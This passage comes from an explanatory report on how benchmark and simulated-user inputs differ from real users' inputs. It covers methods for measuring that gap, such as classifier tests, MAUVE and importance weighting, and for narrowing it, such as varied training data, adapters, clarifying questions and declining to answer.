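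Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five attempts give only a rough idea of how hard a task is. An agent that succeeds on a task 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about one time in six, and the task will then look impossible. Later attempts, with people or with the same simulator, would on average go better. The difficulty levels in Seshadri and colleagues' study were unstable in this way. When they asked the simulator to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to another level. Zhou and colleagues' study is less exposed to this problem because it based difficulty on the results of all the simulators together. Its errors also went in both directions, but the direction depended on the simulator. Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it was with people, and the four models specially trained to imitate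 people made it look worse.

The simulator also represented some groups better than others. Among the American participants, it differed by an average of 11.7 points from white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points from Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second, a difference that remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries could be due to chance.

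Some of the failures with people may have happened because the participants were playing customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. Real customers also make some of the participants' mistakes, such as giving an unclear answer. But participants can also overlook part of their assigned instructions, whereas real customers have their own requests and need no instructions. Success rates may therefore be lower with participants than they would be with real customers.

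### A simulator trained on people's messages

LLMs that run chatbots have been trained to be helpful, complete and clear, which prepares them poorly to imitate a user in a hurry. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, therefore trained models to play the user. They took 343,951 real English conversations with ChatGPT from the WildChat collection and had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each user wanted. They then trained each model to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker where the user had stopped replying. The larger of the two models, UserLM-8b, has eight billion weights.

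UserLM-8b's messages were close to people's on several measures. A program that detects machine-written text gave people's opening messages an average score of 90% for being human, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's and 3% for GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o played a user, it almost never ended a conversation at the right point. It also slipped out of the role by answering its own quiz questions about 60% of the time when the assistant claimed not to know. Although GPT-4o is the stronger assistant, GPT-4o-mini played the user better on three of the six measures, including how reliably it stayed in the role. Naous and colleagues got better results by starting from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

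Naous and colleagues then had the user simulators bring 65 mathematics and programming tasks to GPT-4o. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic.

Lower scores with UserLM-8b may reflect a more realistic simulation of users, but nobody had people attempt the same tasks, and a bad simulator can lower a score as easily as a good one. UserLM-8b passed on only about three-quarters of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also added demands far more often than GPT-4o did, such as requiring a particular name for a function. People also leave out information and add demands, but the experiment does not show whether they do so as often.

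The results on tau-bench give some reason to doubt the realism of specially trained user simulators. UserLM-8b's index was 62.0, below that of GPT-4o and most other general-purpose models. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and it put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details in a message as people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's low success rate with the specially trained simulators to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to realism. UserLM-8b also faced a distribution mismatch, because it had been trained on short summaries of ordinary chats and not on detailed customer roles.

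*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 user simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and reports a large gap for every kind of simulator. Pairing simulators with different weaknesses narrowed the gap somewhat.

### Ranking, finding faults and estimating error

Generated inputs are most dependable for rough rankings. In the Turkish experiment, the six recognisers ranked in the same order on every synthetic version of the Common Voice recordings as on the real ones. With 19 recognisers, between about 2% and 11% of the pairs changed places, depending on the voice. Synthetic speech can therefore be used to tell a good recogniser from a poor one, but not to choose between two close competitors. This may not hold for other kinds of test, since the models ranked differently on the human-written and generated versions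 of the reading tests.

It is still unclear whether tests with simulated customers rank customer-service agents correctly. Both tau-bench studies tested only one agent with people, so they cannot settle this, although ranking is the purpose of most benchmarks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark whose simulated user gives feedback at five levels of detail. GPT-5 did significantly better with more detailed feedback. If some agents benefit more than others from a helpful user, the choice of simulator could change their ranking.

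Inputs used to find faults need not be typical. If a simulated customer gets an agent to cancel the wrong order, one confirmed case is enough to justify a repair. The main drawback is false alarms. In about a quarter of the Turkish comparisons, a recogniser made an error on the synthetic sentence and none on the real one, so somebody has to check each suspected fault before trying to fix it. The automatic scoring needs checking too. On tau-bench, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, though they may have missed some wrong entries in the database. A test that finds no faults is weaker evidence than one that finds a fault, because a polite simulator that supplies every detail will seldom trigger the failures that vague or impatient customers cause.

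Machine-generated inputs are least suited to estimating how often a system will be wrong in use, because both the kinds of input and their proportions have to be right. Before relying on such an estimate, an evaluator needs results on at least some of the same tasks from people in the groups who will use the system. For speech, an evaluator can roughly judge the estimate's precision by how many real recordings would be as informative as the synthetic set. Tuncer and colleagues write that a set equivalent to ten recordings cannot support a word error rate reported to one decimal place.

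## Methods for measuring and narrowing the gap

To measure how often a system will fail its users, evaluators first need to collect a sample of those users' inputs. They then compare the sample with the benchmark, re-score the benchmark to match the sample, and confirm the result with a paired test.

### Collecting real inputs

People have to consent to the use of their messages. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to use their conversations. An evaluator whose product has no users yet can ask future users what they would want from it. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) did this for a chatbot at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. It asked students for questions they had recently needed answered, and 89 students supplied 322 different ones.

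Both methods can distort the sample. Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that survey fatigue may make people write shorter questions than they would send to a chatbot. In logs, a few prolific users can dominate. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of requests for stories in WildChat, found that some users kept resubmitting edited versions of the same prompt. When the researchers could identify an earlier version, it was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time, so drawing one message per conversation does not prevent repetition. Limiting the number of messages per person works better, but researchers can identify WildChat users only roughly, by their hashed IP addresses.

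Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions. If a system succeeds on about half of 100 questions, chance can move the result by up to about 10 points either way. That is precise enough to reveal a 30-point gap but not to choose between two similar systems.

### Comparing the sample with the benchmark

An evaluator can compare benchmark inputs with real ones by training a classifier to tell them apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure. The evaluator takes equal numbers of benchmark and real inputs, labels each with its source, shuffles them, and splits them into two parts. The classifier trains on the first part and predicts the sources in the second. If the two kinds of input have the same distribution, it should be right about half the time. With 400 inputs in the second part, its accuracy would seldom fall outside 45% to 55% by chance,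 so 60% is good evidence of a difference. Torralba and Efros used the same idea in 2011 to identify which collection a photograph came from.

But a difference may be harmless. If every benchmark question ends in a question mark and users leave it out, the classifier will be right nearly every time, even if the missing mark never changes the system's answers. *Failing Loudly* (2018) therefore separates three tasks: detecting a difference, finding the inputs responsible for it, and judging whether it does harm. Reading the real inputs that the classifier recognised most confidently helps with the second task, while the third requires checking the system's answers.

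MAUVE measures the difference between two collections of text as a number between 0 and 1. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *MAUVE* to compare machine-written text with human text. These can differ because the machine writes things that people seldom write, or because it never writes things that people often do. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a program groups similar lists into clusters. The evaluator then counts the share of each collection that falls into each cluster.

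Call the two sets of shares P and Q. The program compares each of them with a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, because comparing them directly can give an infinite distance when one collection has nothing in some cluster. The distance from P to the mixture is

KL(P, R) = P₁ × ln(P₁/R₁) + P₂ × ln(P₂/R₂) + … + Pₖ × ln(Pₖ/Rₖ)

where k is the number of clusters, and the distance from Q has the same form. The program converts each distance into e^(−c × distance), where c is a fixed constant, so that a distance of zero becomes 1. The two results are the coordinates of a point. Varying λ between 0 and 1 draws a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it.

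Suppose that 90% of benchmark questions are in a cluster of complete sentences and 10% are in a cluster of fragments, while for users' questions the shares are 40% and 60%. If λ is one half, the mixture is 65% complete sentences and 35% fragments. The benchmark's distance from this mixture is 0.17, and the users' distance is 0.13. If c is 1, these distances become 0.85 and 0.88. Two identical collections would give 1 for both values.

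The area also depends on the language model, the clustering and c, so a MAUVE score is hard to interpret by itself. An evaluator can calculate the score for two random samples from the same collection and use that as a baseline.

### Shifts in prompts over time and between groups

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) applies MAUVE to the English prompts in WildChat, which date from April 2023 to May 2024. It divides the prompts in three ways: into 12 successive periods, into eight groups of users based on when they first appeared and how much they wrote, and into nine regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

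They then tested whether these differences affect a model. They fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of each of several small LLMs on prompts from one group, with answers from OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned a second copy on prompts from the group it would be tested on, excluding the test prompts. Both copies answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The table gives the results for the copy trained on the other group, averaged over three models and 192 pairings. In the comparison across time periods, this copy was trained only on prompts from earlier periods.

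| Groups divided by | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Two random samples of WildChat prompts had an average MAUVE of 0.96, so prompts do differ considerably between periods, types of user and regions.

The 88% is the share of comparisons that a model lost to a copy trained on the test group's own prompts. It does not measure a drop in accuracy or the share of wrong answers, since a losing answer may still have been usable.

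The loss rates also lack a baseline like the 0.96 for MAUVE. Comparing two copies trained on different random samples of the same prompts would provide one. The loss rates also don't follow MAUVE closely. By that measure, the types of user differed less than the periods did, but the loss rate between types of user was twice as high. The design may explain part of this, since both copies in the time comparison drew on the same early periods.

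Repeated prompts may have inflated the other two loss rates. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but this would leave edited versions of the same prompt in the data. The copy trained on the test group's prompts may have seen near-duplicates of the test questions, along with good answers. Both of the Pennsylvania prompts printed by the researchers are requests for a script about college sports, which could reflect one person's habit. The time result is easier to believe because it is smaller, with training on older prompts being a modest disadvantage.

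### Re-scoring the benchmark

If an evaluator knows how common each kind of input is in use, they can adjust the benchmark score without collecting new answers. This is importance weighting. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) gives the principle, which for a benchmark of n items becomes

estimated error in use = (1/n) × [w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + wₙ × lossₙ]

where the weight w of an item is the share of its kind in use divided by the share of its kind in the benchmark. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

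| | Complete sentences | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 45 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| Share in use | 40% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 | 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 |
| Wrong answers after weighting | 20 | 120 |

The error rate is 6.5% on the benchmark and an estimated 14% in real use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends this kind of adjustment for benchmarks that publish a separate score for each subject, using usage logs to determine each subject's share of real use.

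If the inputs haven't been sorted into kinds, the weights can come from the classifier that distinguishes the two collections. If the collections are the same size and the classifier gives an item a probability e of coming from the benchmark, the item's weight is (1 − e)/e. An item that looks typical of the benchmark, with e at 0.8, gets a weight of 0.25, while one that looks like a user's, with e at 0.1, gets a weight of 9. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) uses this method to adjust panels of simulated consumers.

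Large weights make the estimate less reliable, because a few items then determine most of it. The effective sample size measures this:

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

In the example, the effective sample size is about 265, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 265 ordinary questions. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* describes a panel of 10,000 whose effective size falls to 100. Weighting on a few broad features, such as topic and length, usually gives steadier results than estimating a weight from every detail of the text.

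*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that importance weighting also assumes that the same input has the same right answer in the benchmark and in use. Items of one kind must also be about equally hard in both. If an editor carefully shortened the benchmark's fragments, giving them a weight of 6 will not make them resemble a user's fragments.

### When the benchmark lacks a kind of input

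Weighting can't make up for a kind of question that the benchmark lacks. For their university chatbot, Kucia and Gawlik compared the 322 student questions with 1,851 that Google's Gemini Notebook had generated from the faculty's web pages and documents. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones, so a generated question about schedules would get a weight of about 3.3. But 7.5% of the students' questions concerned the academic calendar, and none of the generated ones did. The system's error rate on those questions is unknown, so even if the rest of the estimate were perfect, they could add anywhere from 0 to 7.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

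Weighting by topic would not have been enough for the other questions either. The chatbot has to find the right page before it can answer, so Kucia and Gawlik measured how often that page was among the first five search results for the 165 student questions with a single correct source page. Dense search compares texts by meaning, and hybrid search also compares exact keywords.

| Search method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
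|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB software | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant software | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant software | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

Success rates were lower on students' questions than on generated ones in six of the seven largest topics that both collections shared. Length may be one reason, since a keyword search has few words to match in a question like "Timetable?" The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8, and a random generated question was longer than a random student question about 96% of the time.

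The difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is three questions and could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence for Kucia and Gawlik's claim that the ranking of the methods reversed. The evidence is stronger that hybrid search lost its lead, and it took eight times as long as the fastest method. All three methods also did poorly in absolute terms. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, although choosing those pages requires knowing the questions in advance.

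A lip-reading test from South Korea shows that a single score can hide the same problem. For *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues trained a model to transcribe silent video of people's faces. The model's character error rate on the official test of OLKAVS, a collection of studio recordings, was 10.0% with one set of cameras and 12.2% with another. The best previously published figure was 26.6%.

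The researchers then tested all 106 speakers who had been kept out of training and had a full set of recordings. When the system produced text with a faster but less accurate method, the error rate ranged from 1.0% for the easiest speaker to 52.2% for the hardest. The table gives the results by type of speaker and material, using the same method as the official score. The professionals in the table are mainly announcers and actors.

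| Speaker and material | Clips | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reading a sentence found in the training text | 6,561 | 1.6% |
| Ordinary, reading a new sentence | 1,463 | 6.4% |
| Professional, reading a sentence found in the training text | 474 | 6.9% |
| Professional, reading a new sentence | 407 | 15.3% |
| Professional, speaking freely | 2,579 | 29.1% |

More than half of the clips are in the top row. The official test is similar. Most of its sentences also occur in the training text, spoken by other people, and about two-thirds of its clips come from ordinary speakers. Park and colleagues conclude that the official score mostly reflects the easiest case.

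They want the model to help people talk to an assistant on a crowded train, where most users would be ordinary speakers talking freely. OLKAVS has no recordings of ordinary speakers talking freely, so they cannot reweight the table to represent these users. Speaking freely added 13.8 points to the professionals' error rate on new sentences. Adding the same amount to the ordinary speakers' 6.4% gives about 20%, but this assumes, untested, that free speech raises both groups' error rates equally.

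### Confirming the cause with a paired test

Comparing scores on two collections shows that they differ, but not why. The students' questions were shorter than the generated ones and were about different things. To isolate the effect of wording, an evaluator could rewrite each student question as a complete sentence, without adding information, and run both versions. If the success rate rises, brevity was part of the problem; otherwise the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the pages students ask about.

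A paired test needs fewer inputs than a comparison of two separate samples, because only the items whose result changes count toward the difference. Suppose a system answers 200 requests, each written in both a casual and a tidy form. It gets 30 right only in the tidy form and 10 right only in the casual form, so its accuracy is 10 percentage points lower on the casual form. If the form made no difference, the 40 changed results should split about evenly. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance in only about 2 of every 1,000 tests.

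People should also attempt both versions. If they fail on the casual version too, the request is probably missing information needed to answer it, and training the system on more requests like it may not help.

### Training on more varied recordings

The most direct way to narrow the gap is to train on inputs like those the system will receive. The web-trained models of 2021 and 2022 did this on a huge scale, but smaller collections can help too. In *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech*, Wagner and Zusag (2026) trained a forced aligner on 149 hours of speech, about half of it conversation. A forced aligner uses a recording and its transcript to find when each word starts and ends, which is useful for subtitles and for measuring pauses in speech therapy.

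The transcripts kept every "um" and marked sounds such as laughter, which aligners otherwise tend to treat as part of the neighbouring words. Wagner and Zusag gave these sounds their own units in the model. They represented the audio with features from WavLM, a network already trained on large amounts of speech. To make the aligner less sensitive to noise, they fitted one processing step on clean recordings and copies with music mixed in.

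The table compares its average timing error with that of the Montreal Forced Aligner, the usual tool. The third collection contains speech from people who stutter.

| | Read speech | Conversation | Speech with stuttering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, best released version | 18.6 ms | 25.3 ms | 122.0 ms |
| Montreal, retrained on the 149 hours | 18.8 ms | 24.2 ms | 136.7 ms |
| New aligner | 20.5 ms | 20.6 ms | 76.9 ms |

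The new aligner was as accurate on conversation as on read speech. It was 1.9 milliseconds less accurate than the older tool on read speech, a small loss for anyone who works with conversation.

The training data alone explains little of the improvement. Retraining the older aligner on the same recordings lowered its error on conversation by about one millisecond and raised it on stuttered speech. Replacing the older sound features with WavLM's helped more, cutting the error on conversation from 27.2 to 20.6 milliseconds. The special units helped most next to laughter, where they cut the error from 107.8 to 52.4 milliseconds.

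Saving computation also hurt accuracy more on conversation than on read speech, much as it did when Dragon skipped frames in the 1990s. The Montreal aligner saves time by dropping candidate timings that fall too far behind the best one so far. With its default limit, the error was 20.1 milliseconds on read speech and 48.0 on conversation. A much looser limit gave the 18.6 and 25.3 in the table, so the default nearly doubled the error on conversation. Users can recover that loss by changing a setting, but the search will be slower.

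Training a model on more varied data doesn't have to make it worse on tidy inputs. Park and colleagues trained one version of their lip-reading model only on video from directly in front of the speaker and another on video from nine angles. The two did about equally well on video from the front. On video from cameras above the mouth, the front-only version made 18.9 more errors per 100 characters than it did from the front, while the nine-angle version made 5.8 more. The nine-angle version needed more data and computation because it trained on about five times as many clips.

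### Detecting unfamiliar prompts inside a model

Developers who can't collect or label everything need to find the inputs a model would learn most from. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal calculations to find them. An LLM processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each list from a few features chosen from a large set. On familiar text, it should need few features and rebuild the list accurately.

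Suresh and colleagues combine the two signs of unfamiliarity into an energy score:

rebuilding error / typical rebuilding error + z₁ × ln((1 − p₁)/p₁) + z₂ × ln((1 − p₂)/p₂) + …

Here z is how strongly a feature is active, and p is how often it was active on the training text. A feature active half the time adds nothing, while one active 1% of the time adds 4.6 per unit of strength.

The first test of the idea used a small model trained only on children's stories without spelling mistakes. When every word contained a typo, the model used nearly 30% more features. With typos in half the words, the average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores of altered and clean stories overlapped considerably, so the score would often fail to distinguish lightly misspelt text from clean text.

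The score was more useful for choosing training examples. The researchers sorted misspelt stories into ten equal groups by energy and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each group. After training on stories from the top 30%, the model's loss on new misspelt stories was over 3% lower than after training on the bottom 10%. It also took only two-thirds as many steps to match the final loss of the copy trained on the bottom 10%. The gain was modest, the model was very small, and a program generated the typos.

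They also tested larger models on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. Most of the losses that Liu's group found were smaller, even with twice as many typing errors. The two studies used different programs and models, which may explain the difference. The models may also have memorised some of the questions, since the losses were smaller on a version of MMLU designed to avoid questions found in training data.

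Finally, Suresh and colleagues used the features to change a model. They took passages from the SQuAD reading test, along with versions containing a speech recogniser's errors, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its features on the faulty passages moved closer to their average on the clean ones. Exact-match accuracy on the faulty passages rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, close to the original model's 60.0% on clean ones. Accuracy on clean passages also rose, to 67.9%, so the gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6. Both gains are useful, but most of the improvement was not specific to recognition errors.

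### Averaging old and new weights

Fine-tuning can make a model better on the new data and worse elsewhere. When OpenAI adapted CLIP to ImageNet, for instance, the gain did not carry over to other sets of pictures. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, proposed averaging each weight before and after fine-tuning:

new weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

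With α at 0.5, a weight that went from 0.40 to 0.60 becomes 0.50. On five sets of pictures that differ from ImageNet, the averaged models were 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than those from earlier methods. Accuracy on ImageNet itself also rose, by 1.6 points.

The averaged model is no larger or slower than the original, but the developer needs both sets of weights and has to choose α. Choosing it by benchmark score alone could favour a model that does worse on users' inputs, so the developer should also test on a sample of those.

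### Adapting to one person

A phone or dictation program often serves a single owner, who can supply recordings for training. Park and colleagues tried this with twelve people on whom their lip-reading model performed poorly. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained an adapter, a set of additional weights equal to 4.6% of the model's size. Training on 7 minutes of a person's video lowered the error rate by an average of 2.1 points, and training on 29 minutes lowered it by 3.6. For eight speakers chosen at random, the error rate fell by about 2 points on average.

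Recordings from the front also helped at other camera angles, so the owner does not have to repeat the session at every angle. Errors fell by 11% to 46% for ordinary speakers, but by only 7% to 10% for professionals, many of whose clips were free speech. Adapting the part of the model that handles language hardly helped, even with half an hour of a person's own sentences. Park and colleagues think free speech requires a better general model of how people word things when they talk.

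Adapting a model to one person can make it worse for other people. Retraining nearly all of the model's weights gave the device's owner a slightly larger gain than the adapter did, at 4.2 points, but it raised the error rate for 50 other people by 8.3 points, compared with 1.0 for the adapter. The adapter is a separate 44-megabyte file, so the program can switch it off when somebody else uses the device.

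### Correcting the input first

A system can also clean up an input before the main model receives it, for example by fixing spelling, removing noise or cropping a photograph. This step is easy to add because it leaves the model unchanged. Borji cropped ObjectNet photographs to the object and recovered some of the accuracy that networks had lost on them, but he drew the boxes by hand. A program that drew them automatically would sometimes crop to the wrong object.

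Correction can also destroy information, as the silence filter did with whispered speech in the tests by Mansoor and colleagues. A spelling program may replace an unusual surname with a common word. Developers can limit the damage by giving the model both the original and the corrected input. Tests of the correction step should include tidy inputs, because unnecessary corrections can introduce errors.

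Strong LLMs already interpret most misspelt words correctly, so a separate spelling-correction step is probably more useful for small models. It cannot supply missing facts to a model of any size.

### Asking a question

If a request leaves out something important, the system can ask for it. In the RealSWE tests, coding agents lost 8 points on bug reports that left out the desired behaviour, so an agent that asked for it might recover some or all of those points. The gain would be smaller if developers gave vague answers or if the agent asked about something else.

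Whether an agent should ask a clarifying question depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose a question takes a developer half a minute to answer and a wrong fix wastes ten minutes. Asking saves time on average if the agent would otherwise guess wrong more than 5% of the time and the answer would prevent the mistake. If the wrong fix could delete data, a much smaller chance of a wrong guess would justify asking.

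When a model asks a clarifying question, the answer arrives in a later message, and the models that Laban and colleagues tested did worse when details came over several turns. An agent might therefore do better if it combined the request and the answers into a single instruction and started over with that. People also cannot always answer an open-ended question. A patient may not know which symptom matters, so a medical chatbot has to ask about specific symptoms instead of inviting the patient to add anything relevant.

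### Declining to answer

For some requests, the best response is to decline or refer the person to somebody who can help. Kucia and Gawlik could not match 49% of the students' questions to a single page. Some of these needed current or personal information that the chatbot did not have, and others were too vague. The generated questions could not test how the chatbot handles such cases, because each came from a document that contained the answer.

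A system can also decline to answer when an input looks unfamiliar, for instance when its energy score is above some limit. This lowers the error rate among the answers it does give, but the refusals may fall mainly on people whose inputs are unusual. Suppose a system gets 4% of 900 ordinary requests wrong and 30% of 100 unusual ones, for an overall error rate of 6.6%. If it declines 2% of the ordinary requests and 60% of the unusual ones, but can't tell within either group which answers would be wrong, the error rate among its answers falls to 5.1%. People with unusual requests then get an answer only 40% of the time, and 30% of those answers are still wrong.

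Reporting only the 5.1% would make it look as if the system had improved for everyone. Reporting the share of requests answered and the error rate for each group shows which groups get fewer answers or more errors. Unless a person or another service handles the declined requests, the developer has replaced some of the wrong answers with no answer.
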